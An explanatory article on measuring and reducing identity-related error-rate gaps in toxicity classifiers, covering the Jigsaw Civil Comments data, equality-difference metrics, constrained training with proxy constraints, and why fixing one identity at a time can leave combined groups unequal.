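# Debiasing a toxicity classifier for several social identities at once

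## Toxicity classifiers and the errors they make about groups

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether a written comment is abusive. Newspapers, forums and social networks use these classifiers to hide comments or send them to a human moderator, because people post far more than moderators can read. The classifiers make more mistakes about some groups than others. For example, a classifier may flag a harmless sentence about gay people but allow the same sentence about straight people. Attempts to even out these mistakes are called debiasing. Most of that work deals with one social category at a time, often gender, although a single comment may mention women, Black people and Muslims together.

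The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and identifies 241 research papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will remain in use after that, because Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion.

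### From a score to a decision

This kind of toxicity classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the website picks a threshold, such as 0.7, and the software flags every comment that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments. The score doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Hartmann and colleagues note that a Perspective score doesn't measure how severe a comment is or how common such comments are, and that researchers chose thresholds study by study, often without reporting them.

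With a threshold in place, every comment falls into one of four boxes. The counts below are invented, for a site with 10,000 comments.

| Comments that mention | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed | Non-toxic, flagged | Non-toxic, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 70 | 30 | 45 | 855 |
| Muslims | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| Anyone or no one (all comments) | 750 | 250 | 720 | 8,280 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier wrongly flags. It is 160 out of 800, or 20%, for comments that mention Muslims, 5% for those that mention Christians, and 8% for the whole site. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses. It is 40 out of 200, or 20%, for Muslims, 30% for Christians, and 25% for the site. The base rate is the share of comments mentioning a group that are toxic, which is 20% for Muslims and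 10% for Christians. Changing the classifier or its threshold can change the two error rates but not the base rate, which depends only on the comments and their labels.

In this example, the classifier is more likely to flag a comment if it mentions Muslims, so it flags more harmless comments about them and misses less abuse. Anything that raises the scores of all comments about a group has both effects.

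A false positive removes a harmless comment, often one written by a member of the group it mentions. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) describe marginalised people losing comments because they referred to their own identity. A false negative leaves abuse up for the people it targets to read. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective has made both errors, over-flagging LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs while under-detecting hate against marginalised groups.

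The harm a biased classifier does depends on how the site uses its scores. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, imagine a classifier that scores every comment with the word "gay" above the threshold. If the site deletes all comments above the threshold, gay topics become hard to discuss there. If the site holds all comments for review and moderators start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" get published sooner than others. For this reason, Dixon and colleagues distinguish "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", a property of its use.

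### How a group's name becomes a sign of toxicity

A toxicity classifier learns to associate the word "gay" with toxicity from examples that people have labelled. Dixon and colleagues trained theirs on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. Since about 9.6% of comments in their test sample were toxic, these rounded figures imply that almost six in ten comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58). On such data, flagging every comment that contains "gay" would be right more often than wrong, and a classifier trained on it would have few harmless uses to learn from in telling the insult from the description. The classifier therefore gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The imbalance was milder for "muslim", which appeared in 0.2% of toxic comments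 and 0.1% of comments overall, while "feminist" was equally common in both.

To check whether the imbalance was the cause, Dixon and colleagues trained two more versions. They added 4,620 non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles to the first version's training data, chosen to contain the over-represented identity words, and 4,620 randomly chosen passages to the second's. The spread of false positive rates across identity words fell by 29% in the first version and rose by 5% in the second. So the imbalance does cause bias, and adding targeted data reduces it, but most of the spread remained.

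Part of the imbalance comes from how researchers collect data. Harmful posts make up at most about 3% of tweets, so annotators given a random sample would read mostly harmless text. Dataset builders therefore search for keywords and topics that tend to attract abuse. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) describe how this method ties particular words to the toxic label, which harms the communities the data should help protect.

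A more modern classifier has the same problem. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) examined one built on RoBERTa, a large pre-trained language model, and trained on some 1.8 million comments from the platform Civil Comments with an objective meant to reduce identity bias. The researchers took random tweets, shifted the model's internal representation of each towards sentences of the form "These people are terrible" or "These people are wonderful", and recorded whether the toxicity score rose. With "these people" as the subject, only negative adjectives raised the score. With Black people, gay people or Muslims as the subject, positive adjectives raised it too, so even a shift towards "Black people are wonderful" made a tweet score as more toxic. With disabled people as the subject, even very negative adjectives did not raise it. The test covers one sentence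 pattern and measures sensitivity, not error rates, but it shows that this classifier over-reacts to some groups and under-reacts to another. Applying the same adjustment to every score could not fix both errors.

### The Jigsaw data

Civil Comments closed in 2017 and made its archive public. Jigsaw paid for the labels, and Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). About 450,000 of these comments also have identity labels. About ten people rated each comment, though some comments had more than 100 raters, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). The toxicity value of a comment is the fraction of raters who found it toxic or very toxic. Researchers usually convert that fraction to a yes-or-no label with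 a threshold of one half.

Raters assigned the identity labels by ticking options from a list in answer to questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" The labels therefore record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. A comment about mosques may have a Muslim label even if an atheist wrote it, and a Muslim's comment about football has no such label. Error rates calculated from these data can measure how a classifier handles comments about Muslims, but not whether it treats Muslim writers worse than others.

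An identity is a social category such as gender, race or religion. A group is one value within an identity, such as women or Muslims. A combined group consists of people or comments that fall in groups of two or more identities, such as Black men. A comment can fall in a combined group without specifically mentioning people who belong to that combination. For example, *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (Cheng, Ge and Liu, 2022) includes an example that mentions "old hippie men and women" in one sentence and Black and Hispanic voters in a later one. It has both gender and race labels but never specifically mentions Black men or Black women.

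Research on several identities at once has relied on a subset of 403,957 comments. Gencoglu (2020), in *Cyberbullying Detection with Fairness Constraints*, used it to study gender, and Cheng and colleagues extended the analysis to seven groups in three identities:

| Identity | Group mentioned | Share of comments | Base rate (share toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Gender | Female | 13.2% | 13.7% |
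| Race | Black | 3.7% | 31.4% |
| Race | White | 6.2% | 28.1% |
| Religion | Christian | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Religion | Jewish | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Religion | Muslim | 5.2% | 22.8% |
| All comments | | 100% | 11.4% |

The toxicity rates for comments that mention the two genders are 1.3 percentage points apart, and both are close to the overall rate. Comments that mention Black people and comments that mention white people also have fairly similar rates, but both are about two and a half times the overall rate. Rates vary most by religion, from below the overall rate for comments that mention Christians to twice the overall rate for those that mention Muslims. The groups also differ in size. Roughly 7,700 comments mention Jewish people, and about 1,200 of these are toxic. Only part of the data is set aside for testing, so a false negative rate for this group is calculated from few cases.

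These base rates describe this sample, not online discussion in general. In the full archive, 8.0% of comments are toxic, compared with 11.4% in the subset. Jigsaw had used earlier models to select some comments likely to mention an identity, so that raters would see them often, and such comments are more often toxic. In a nearly identical subset of 405,130 comments, Reichert and colleagues counted 226,234 that mentioned at least one identity. Of these, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest.

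Reichert and colleagues also trained several simple classifiers on the archive and reported that both error rates were two to three times higher on comments that mention an identity. For their best network, a small one with two layers, they reported false positive rates of 3% against 1% and false negative rates of 8% against 3%. The false negative rates are hard to believe, because a classifier with errors that low would rank a toxic comment above a non-toxic one at least 89% of the time, and the reported figure for this network is 76%. The numbers fit much better if they are shares of all comments rather than shares of the toxic or non-toxic ones. On that reading, the false positive rate is still about three times as high for identity comments, but the false negative rates are roughly 54% and 44%, a much smaller gap. Most of the reported difference in false negatives would then arise because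 toxic comments are more common among those that mention an identity.

### Adding the gaps up

To compare whole classifiers, researchers want one number instead of a table of error rates. Dixon and colleagues introduced two such measures, the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED). Each adds up, over all groups *g*, the distance between the group's error rate and the rate on the whole dataset:

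$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{g} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_g| \qquad \text{FNED} = \sum_{g} |\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_g|$$

With the invented counts above, FPED for the two religious groups is |8 − 5| + |8 − 20| = 15 percentage points, and FNED is |25 − 30| + |25 − 20| = 10 points. Total bias is their sum, 25 points or 0.25. When a study covers several identities, total bias is the sum of FPED and FNED over all of them. A score of zero means that every group has the same error rates as the whole dataset, which the fairness literature calls equality of odds. Gencoglu used total bias to judge a classifier trained under limits on how far each group's error rates may deviate, and *C2PO* (2025) applies the same formulas to large language models.

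Dixon and colleagues calculated these sums on synthetic comments. They filled sentence templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]" with a wide range of identity words, which produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Every word appears in the same sentences, so any difference in error rates must come from the word. In real comments, people write different things about Muslims than about Christians, and some of those things are harder to classify, so a gap measured on the Jigsaw data reflects both the classifier's reaction to a word and the difficulty of the comments containing it. But the templates are very simple, and Borkan and colleagues found more bias in Perspective on real comments than on synthetic ones.

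The sums also count treating a group better than average the same as treating it worse. In the example, three of the 15 FPED points come from Christians, whom the classifier treats better than average. An identity with three groups has more terms to add than one with two. The result changes with the threshold, which is why Borkan and colleagues prefer measures that work on the scores directly. It also depends on the reference rate, since Muslims can be compared with the whole dataset or only with other religious groups. Finally, the sums ignore accuracy. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) points out that a model that gives every comment the same answer gets a perfect zero on both sums but is useless.

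Cheng and colleagues observe that most published methods for debiasing toxicity classifiers treat each identity separately. For example, a site might retrain its classifier until comments about men and comments about women get the same error rates. The retrained classifier also scores comments about Black people, Jews and Muslims, and its errors on those comments may decrease, stay the same or increase.

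## How the training objective works, for one identity and for several

Training a toxicity classifier adjusts the numbers inside a network (its weights) until the network's scores match the human labels as closely as possible. The classification loss measures how far the scores and labels disagree. Because the loss is an average over all comments, it can be low even if the classifier makes many errors on comments about a small group. Gencoglu kept this loss but added limits on how far each group's error rates may deviate from the overall rates. Cheng and colleagues later adapted the method to several identities by changing the rate they compare each group against.

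In Gencoglu's classifier, a pre-trained language model called sentence-DistilBERT converts each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small three-layer network turns those numbers into a score. Training changes only the small network. If the language model associates a group's name with hostile language, that association stays in the numbers, and the small network has to learn to offset it.

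### Limits on the gaps

Gencoglu's objective is:

$$\min_{\theta} f_L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_i| < \tau_{\text{FNR}} \ \text{ and } \ |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_i| < \tau_{\text{FPR}} \ \text{ for every group } i$$

θ stands for the weights and $f_L$ for the classification loss. The two τ values are the tolerances, the largest deviations that training allows. For gender, Gencoglu set them at 2 percentage points for false negatives and 3 for false positives. If the overall FPR is 8%, the rates for comments that mention men and those that mention women must each be between 5% and 11%, so the two rates can still differ by almost 6 points. A classifier that meets all the limits has a total bias below 2 × (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.10. Gencoglu's classifier had a total bias of 0.031 on test data, compared with 0.147 for the same network without constraints.

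With N groups there are 2N constraints, one per group for each error rate. Training becomes less likely to settle on a solution as constraints are added, so Gencoglu rewrote them as four:

$$\max_i \text{FNR}_i - \text{FNR} < \tau_{\text{FNR}} \qquad \text{FNR} - \min_i \text{FNR}_i < \tau_{\text{FNR}}$$

$$\max_i \text{FPR}_i - \text{FPR} < \tau_{\text{FPR}} \qquad \text{FPR} - \min_i \text{FPR}_i < \tau_{\text{FPR}}$$

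The two versions are equivalent. If the group with the highest FPR is less than 3 points above the overall rate, so is every other group, and if the group with the lowest FPR is less than 3 points below it, so is every other group. In another of Gencoglu's experiments, on hate speech in five languages, ten constraints became four. For two genders the number seems to stay at four, but each constraint with an absolute value sets both an upper and a lower limit, so eight limits became four.

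### A smooth stand-in for the error rate

Training software adjusts a network's weights in small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This works because the loss changes smoothly as the scores change.

Error rates change in jumps as the weights change. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 160 of the 800 harmless comments that mention Muslims. If the threshold is 0.7 and a small change in the weights lowers one comment's score from 0.90 to 0.85, the classifier still flags 160 comments. The rate changes only when a score crosses 0.7, and each crossing changes it by 1/800, or 0.125 percentage points. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, so the software can't use it to compute which way to move the weights.

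Gencoglu's solution comes from Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*. They pair each constraint with a proxy constraint, a smooth approximation that does have a useful gradient. The software library that implements their method, Google Research's *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)* (2019), uses an approximation called the hinge loss by default. For a harmless comment, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 + *f*), where *f* is the network's raw output and the classifier flags the comment if *f* is above zero. Three invented comments show the difference:

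| Raw output for a harmless comment | Contribution to the false positive count | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.70 |

If the first comment's output drops from 0.4 to 0.3, its hinge loss falls while the FPR stays the same. But the hinge loss overstates the FPR, because it also penalises comments that the classifier correctly lets through by a small margin. Training that relied on the hinge loss alone would therefore limit that loss rather than the FPR itself.

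Cotter and colleagues therefore use the proxy only where they need a gradient. Their method works with two functions:

$$L_\theta = \lambda_0\, g_0(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, \tilde{g}_i(\theta) \qquad\qquad L_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta)$$

In these formulas, $g_0$ is the classification loss, and $g_i$ is the amount by which the true error rates exceed limit *i*. This amount is negative when the rates are within the limit. The proxy $\tilde{g}_i$ is the same amount calculated with the smooth approximation. The λ values are nonnegative weights on the terms and add up to 1.

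The software adjusts the weights to reduce $L_\theta$. This step requires gradients, so it uses the proxies. The software also adjusts the λ values to increase $L_\lambda$, which requires only the measured error rates. As a result, the penalty $\lambda_i$ tends to grow while the true error rates break limit *i*. Once they meet every limit with some margin, $\lambda_0$ grows instead and training mainly reduces the classification loss.

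Cotter and colleagues describe this as a game between two players, one choosing the weights and the other the penalties. They correctly call the game non-zero-sum, since the players optimise different functions. Gencoglu calls it zero-sum, which would mean that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Cotter and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They constrained recall, the share of high earners that the classifier finds, which is 100% minus the FNR. Recall for women, men, Black people and white people each had to be at least 95% of the overall recall. On test data, the results for the two groups that began below the limit were:

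| Training | Wrong predictions | Women's recall relative to overall | Black people's recall relative to overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge loss for weights and penalties | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Hinge loss for weights, true rates for penalties | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

With the hinge loss for both purposes, training overshot the target and made the classifier less accurate. With true rates for the penalties, the classifier reached the 95% target on the training data without losing accuracy, but narrowly missed it on test data, so meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it on new cases. Cotter and colleagues constrained gender and race in the same run but didn't compare this with constraining either one alone.

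### One training step

Suppose a site wants to debias its classifier for gender, with a tolerance of 3 points for the FPR. A single training step goes as follows, with invented rates:

1. The software draws comments in two streams. The first is a random sample of all comments, and the second contains comments that mention men or women.
2. It calculates the classification loss and the overall error rates from the first stream, and the group error rates from the second. The overall FPR is 8%. For comments that mention men it is 9%, and for those that mention women it is 14%. The highest group rate is 6 points above the overall rate, so it exceeds the limit by 3 points. The lowest group rate is within its limit.
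3. It increases the penalty for the limit on the highest group rate and reduces the penalty for the limit on the lowest.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce $L_\theta$. The proxy pushes down the scores of harmless comments that mention women, if the classifier flags them or comes close to doing so. The classification loss pushes the scores of toxic comments up.

Cotter and colleagues' algorithm updates the penalties and the weights from the same measurements, so a new penalty first affects the weights in the next step. Gencoglu used batches of 128 comments and made 75 passes through the Jigsaw training data, with about 2,200 steps per pass.

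The second stream matters most for small groups. A random batch of 128 Jigsaw comments contains 0.4 toxic comments about Jewish people on average. About two-thirds of batches contain none, so the false negative rate for that group can't be calculated. Gencoglu's second stream has the same shortage because it selects the comments that mention a group from within a batch.

In a tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, the second stream instead contains only comments that mention an identity. For the seven Jigsaw groups, that would raise the average to about one toxic comment about Jewish people per batch. But an FNR based on one comment is either 0% or 100%, so the penalties would still depend largely on chance. In *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library*, Zaldivar (2020) recommends also rebalancing the second dataset so that it contains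 a higher proportion of each group.

Group labels are used only in these measurements. The network's input is the text of the comment, so after training, a site can run the classifier on comments that nobody has labelled by group. This is an advantage over methods that adjust a trained classifier's threshold for each group, which require knowing which group each comment mentions. The site still needs group labels for a sample of new comments if it wants to check that the error rates have stayed close together.

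### What happens when the limits are too tight

Gencoglu warns that very small tolerances can prevent training from settling. If the penalty for a gap in false positives is high, the weights change to close the gap, and the classifier becomes less accurate. The penalty then falls, the weights move back towards higher accuracy, and the gap reopens. For simple models, a stable balance between the weights and the penalties is guaranteed to exist. Cotter and colleagues show that neural networks may have no such balance, so training can swing back and forth indefinitely.

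Their remedy is to save copies of the network during training and pick one at random for each new comment. Cotter and colleagues prove that a mix of at most *m* + 1 copies is enough, where *m* is the number of constraints, and that on average the mix nearly meets those constraints. However, the proof assumes a more powerful optimisation procedure than people use to train neural networks in practice. A random mix can also flag a comment once and let the identical comment through another time, which would be hard for a moderator to justify.

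Gencoglu uses a single network instead, as do Cheng and colleagues. Both save the version with the highest F1 score on a separate validation set. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. When choosing this version, they don't consider whether it meets the limits. Cotter and colleagues' rule for choosing a single model ranks the candidates on both the loss and the size of each violation.

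Training can also produce a classifier that gives every comment the same answer, which meets any tolerance, however small. Only the classification loss penalizes this solution, and in the Jigsaw subset a classifier that flags nothing is right on 88.6% of comments.

Training can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. Zaldivar gives the example of four groups that must all have equal accuracy. If one is much harder to classify, the only solution may be to lower accuracy for the other three. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), a longer companion to the two-player paper, describes a related danger in limits that are multiples of the overall rate. Suppose no group's FPR may exceed 125% of the overall FPR. If the overall rate is 8%, the limit is 10%, and a rate of 20% for comments that mention Muslims breaks it. The classifier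 can meet the limit without lowering that 20% by flagging more harmless comments about everyone else, until the overall rate reaches 16% and the limit rises to 20%. Gencoglu's tolerances are a fixed number of points, which removes the incentive to inflate the limit this way.

Zaldivar considers it safer to set an absolute limit for each group. The TensorFlow tutorial does this by limiting the FPR to 2% on Wikipedia comments that mention sexuality. These comments make up 1.3% of its dataset, and 37% of them are toxic. The resulting classifier had a much lower FPR on them and slightly lower overall accuracy. But the tutorial doesn't limit false negatives, so a classifier could meet the requirement by flagging fewer comments that mention sexuality, including toxic ones.

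The amount of data also affects how tight a limit can sensibly be. A test set of 15% of the Jigsaw subset would contain about 190 toxic comments that mention Jewish people. If a classifier misses a quarter of such comments, the measured FNR has a standard error of about 3 points, more than the 2-point tolerance. A test set of that size therefore can't reliably show whether a classifier meets the limit for this group.

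### Several identities in the same run

The simplest way to cover gender, race and religion together would be to put all seven Jigsaw groups into Gencoglu's constraints and compare each with the overall rate. Gencoglu did something similar with posts from the social network Gab, treating religion, race and nationality as three groups. Comparing those three groups can show whether the classifier makes more errors on posts about race than on other posts, but not whether it treats Black and white people differently, because both belong to the same group.

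Cheng and colleagues considered applying uniform constraints to all seven groups and decided against it. Such constraints would push comments that mention men and comments that mention Black people towards the same error rates. They argue that abuse takes different forms for different identities, so forcing equal error rates across all of them may produce a worse classifier. Their example is that gendered swear words are more common in comments biased about gender than in comments biased about religion. They therefore compare each group only with its own identity:

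$$\min_{\theta} f_L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\text{FNR}_t - \text{FNR}_{tj}| < \tau_{\text{FNR}} \ \text{ and } \ |\text{FPR}_t - \text{FPR}_{tj}| < \tau_{\text{FPR}}$$

The constraints apply to every identity *t* and every group *j* within it. For race, $\text{FPR}_t$ is the rate for the identity as a whole, and $\text{FPR}_{tj}$ is the rate for comments that mention Black people or for those that mention white people. Cheng and colleagues kept Gencoglu's tolerances of 2 and 3 points. They measure the result with a joint bias metric, which adds up the same differences over all groups and identities:

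$$\text{FNED}_J = \sum_{t} \sum_{j} |\text{FNR}_t - \text{FNR}_{tj}| \qquad \text{FPED}_J = \sum_{t} \sum_{j} |\text{FPR}_t - \text{FPR}_{tj}|$$

A classifier that meets every limit for the seven groups has a total bias below 7 × (2 + 3) = 35 points.

Seven groups and two error rates make 14 constraints (four for gender, four for race and six for religion). Gencoglu's shorter form would reduce these to 12, four for each identity, because each identity has its own reference rate. Comparing all seven groups with the overall rate would need only four. None of these versions constrains combined groups, such as Black women, which Gencoglu left to future work.

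In joint debiasing, all the constraints act on the same weights in the same step. If a change that narrows the gap between Black and white people widens the gap between men and women beyond the tolerance, the penalty for gender rises and counteracts the change. Single-identity debiasing for race has no penalty for gender, so nothing corrects this side effect. A 3-point tolerance for gender is still 3 points after race and religion are added to the objective, whereas hand-picked penalties for several goals can interact in unexpected ways. Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints for this reason.

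Research outside toxicity classification gives some support for comparing groups only within an identity. In the companion paper, Cotter and colleagues warn that if some groups are much harder to classify than others, forcing them all to the same rates may leave only useless classifiers. In the Jigsaw data, comments that mention Black or white people are toxic about twice as often as comments that mention men or women, so race and gender may well differ in how hard they are to classify. But Cheng and colleagues didn't train a version that ties all seven groups to the overall rate, so their experiment doesn't show how much comparing only within an identity matters.

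The choice also has a drawback. Cotter and colleagues found that constraints based on larger datasets generally work better, because small datasets raise the risk of useless solutions and overfitting. The overall FPR uses all the non-toxic comments, while the rate for race uses at most a tenth of the comments in the dataset.

Cheng and colleagues don't define the rate for an identity as a whole, which could be the rate over all comments that mention any of its groups or the plain average of the group rates. The choice hardly affects the total for an identity with two groups, because any reference rate between the two group rates gives the same sum, but it does affect the total for religion. Suppose the FPR is 5% for comments that mention Christians, 10% for Jewish people and 20% for Muslims. The plain average is 11.7%, and the three differences add up to 16.7 points. Pooling the comments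 gives a reference rate of about 9.6% and a sum of 15.4 points, if no comment mentions more than one religion. The pooled rate is closer to the rate for Christians because more comments mention them, so the limit is easier to meet for Christians and harder for Muslims.

### How the reference rate changes the result

The difference between an overall comparison and a within-identity comparison can be very large. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of all harmless comments, 25% of those that mention Black people and 23% of those that mention white people. The false positive part of its bias for race is:

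| Comparison | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | \|5 − 25\| + \|5 − 23\| | 38 points |
| Within identity (reference of 24%) | \|24 − 25\| + \|24 − 23\| | 2 points |

The classifier and its decisions are the same in both rows. A study that used the overall comparison for one classifier and the within-identity comparison for another could therefore report a 95% reduction in bias even if both classifiers made the same decisions.

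Comparing each group with the overall rate doesn't show how the classifier treats the groups relative to each other. A second classifier might wrongly flag 20% of all harmless comments, 39% of those that mention Black people and 1% of those that mention white people. Its differences from the overall rate add up to 38 points (19 + 19), the same score as the first classifier's. But the first classifier over-flags any mention of race, while the second over-flags mentions of Black people and hardly ever flags harmless mentions of white people. A site would need to fix these problems in different ways.

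The within-identity comparison does separate these two classifiers, with 2 points for the first and 38 for the second, but it doesn't measure the burden that groups share. With the first classifier, a harmless comment about either racial group is about five times as likely to be flagged as the average harmless comment, which makes race hard to discuss on the site. Some of that excess may arise because comments about race are harder to classify, but people lose their comments either way. The score can also improve when the classifier gets worse. A classifier that wrongly flags 25% of harmless comments about Black people and 5% of those about white people would get a perfect score for false positives on race if it started flagging 25% of both.

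The reference rate also determines what training corrects. With a tolerance of 3 points and the overall rate as the reference, the first classifier exceeds its limits by 17 points for Black people and 15 for white people, so the penalties rise and push both rates down. With the rate for race as the reference, both groups are 1 point from the reference, so the classifier already meets the limits. The constraints on race then don't reduce how many harmless comments about race it flags. Any reduction has to come from the classification loss or as a side effect of the constraints on gender and religion.

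## What arithmetic and theory say about fixing one identity at a time

Total bias has a separate term for each identity. Debiasing for gender alone, with Gencoglu's tolerances, keeps the gender term below 10 points but does not limit the terms for race and religion. In principle, a classifier could treat comments about men and women identically while flagging every comment about Black people and none about white people. Its race term would then be 200 points (100 for each error rate).

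### Closing one gap while another widens

A less extreme case shows how debiasing for gender can leave the total unchanged. Suppose every harmless comment on a site mentions one gender and one race, and the four combined groups are equally large. The table gives invented false positive rates for a classifier before debiasing and for two retrained versions, both of which treat men and women equally.

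| Harmless comments that mention | Before | Uneven correction | Even correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| White women | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Black men | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| **Gender gap** | 15 − 7 = 8 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 11 − 11 = 0 |
| **Race gap** | 15 − 7 = 8 | 18 − 2 = 16 | 15 − 7 = 8 |
| **Total** | 16 | 16 | 8 |

The uneven correction closes the gender gap but widens the race gap by the same amount. The classifier stops flagging harmless comments about white women and flags more of those about Black men. A site that monitored only gender would think the correction had fully succeeded, and the overall false positive rate would fall from 11% to 10%. With the even correction, the false positive rates for both groups of women drop by 4 points and the rates for both groups of men rise by 4. This closes the gender gap, leaves the race gap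 unchanged and halves the sum of the two gaps.

The difference comes down to two comparisons. Write *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the false positive rates on comments about Black women, white women, Black men and white men. With groups of equal size:

$$\text{gender gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|(a-d)+(b-c)| \qquad \text{race gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|(a-d)-(b-c)|$$

The two gaps add up to the larger of |*a* − *d*| and |*b* − *c*|, so lowering the total means shrinking that larger difference. A gender constraint only requires *a* − *d* and *b* − *c* to cancel. They are 16 and −16 after the uneven correction, and 8 and −8 after the even one, so both versions meet the constraint exactly. Classification loss determines which of these solutions training reaches, and it has no term for race. The same arithmetic applies to false negative rates on toxic comments.

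### When fixing gender must also help race

If every comment about women were also about Black people, and every comment about men were also about white people, the gender gap and the race gap would be equal, so closing one would close the other.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the overlap falls. Suppose a share *s* of the harmless comments about women mention Black people and the same share of those about men mention white people, with equal numbers of comments about each gender. Once the gender gap is zero, the race gap equals 2(1 − *s*) times the difference between the rates for white women and Black men. That difference can't exceed 100 points, so the race gap can't exceed 10 points if *s* is 95%. The limit rises to 50 points when *s* is 75%, and to 100 points, the largest possible gap, when *s* is 50%.

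The overlap in the Jigsaw data is far below 95%. Based on the group sizes and base rates given earlier, harmless comments about women make up 11.4% of the subset, while harmless comments about Black or white people make up at most 7.0%. So at least 38% of the harmless comments about women mention neither race. Training could close a modest gender gap by changing decisions on those comments alone, without affecting the results for either racial group.

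Partial overlap can still help, depending on how training makes the correction. Suppose the false positive rate falls by 8 points for every kind of comment about women. If 60% of harmless comments about Black people mention women, compared with 50% of those about white people, the rate falls by 4.8 points for Black people and 4 points for white people. A race gap that disadvantages Black people then narrows by 0.8 points, a tenth of the original correction. If the shares were reversed, the gap would widen by the same amount.

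### Equal within each identity, unequal in combination

Constraining gender and race together rules out the uneven correction above, because the race gap of 16 points would break its limit. But it doesn't rule out the following pattern:

| Harmless comments that mention | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| White people | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| **Average** | 12% | 12% | 12% |

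The gender and race gaps in false positive rate are both zero, yet the classifier is five times as likely to flag a harmless comment about Black women as one about Black men. It meets every false positive limit in single-identity debiasing for gender or race. It also meets the limits in Cheng and colleagues' joint objective, because none of them applies to combined groups such as Black women.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a classifier gives a positive label only to Black men and white women, and to all of them. It selects half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks fair on either attribute alone. They point out that combined groups already matter in moderation, citing a 2017 ProPublica investigation reporting that Facebook's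 hate speech policy protected any group defined by a combination of protected attributes, such as Black women.

Their remedy is to check a very large collection of groups instead of a short list. For a group *g*, they multiply its size by its deviation from the overall false positive rate, and require the product to stay within a limit γ:

$$\Pr[\text{in } g \text{ and harmless}] \times |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_g| \le \gamma$$

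Training is again a game between two players, but there are too many groups to give each its own penalty, so in each round one player, the Auditor, searches for the group with the largest violation. The other player, the Learner, then retrains the classifier with a penalty for that group.

Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The Auditor could form groups from any weighted combination of 18 attributes, mostly about race. The resulting classifiers ranged from one with a 12% error rate and a largest violation of 0.025 to one with a 21% error rate and no violation. A violation of 0.025 could mean that a group making up a quarter of the data has a false positive rate 10 points from the average. Predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong about 30% of the time. They measured these figures on the training data,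 so they don't show how well the equality would hold in new communities.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), tested whether training a classifier to be fair on each attribute separately is enough in practice. On three of four datasets, classifiers trained this way did well on single attributes but much worse on combined groups than classifiers trained with the Auditor.

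### The price of checking every combination

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is equivalent to a learning problem that no fast method is guaranteed to solve, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. They also argue that ordinary learning methods often solve such problems well enough in practice. With only three types of identity, a site can list every combination. The seven Jigsaw groups produce 35 single and combined groups, such as women, Black women and Black Muslim women.

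The more serious problem is that many combinations contain few comments. If mentions of gender, race and religion were independent, only about 37 of the 403,957 Jigsaw comments would mention women, Black people and Jewish people together. A 15% test set would contain five or six of them, too few to estimate either error rate. Mentions are probably not independent, since some comments list several groups, but many combinations would still be small.

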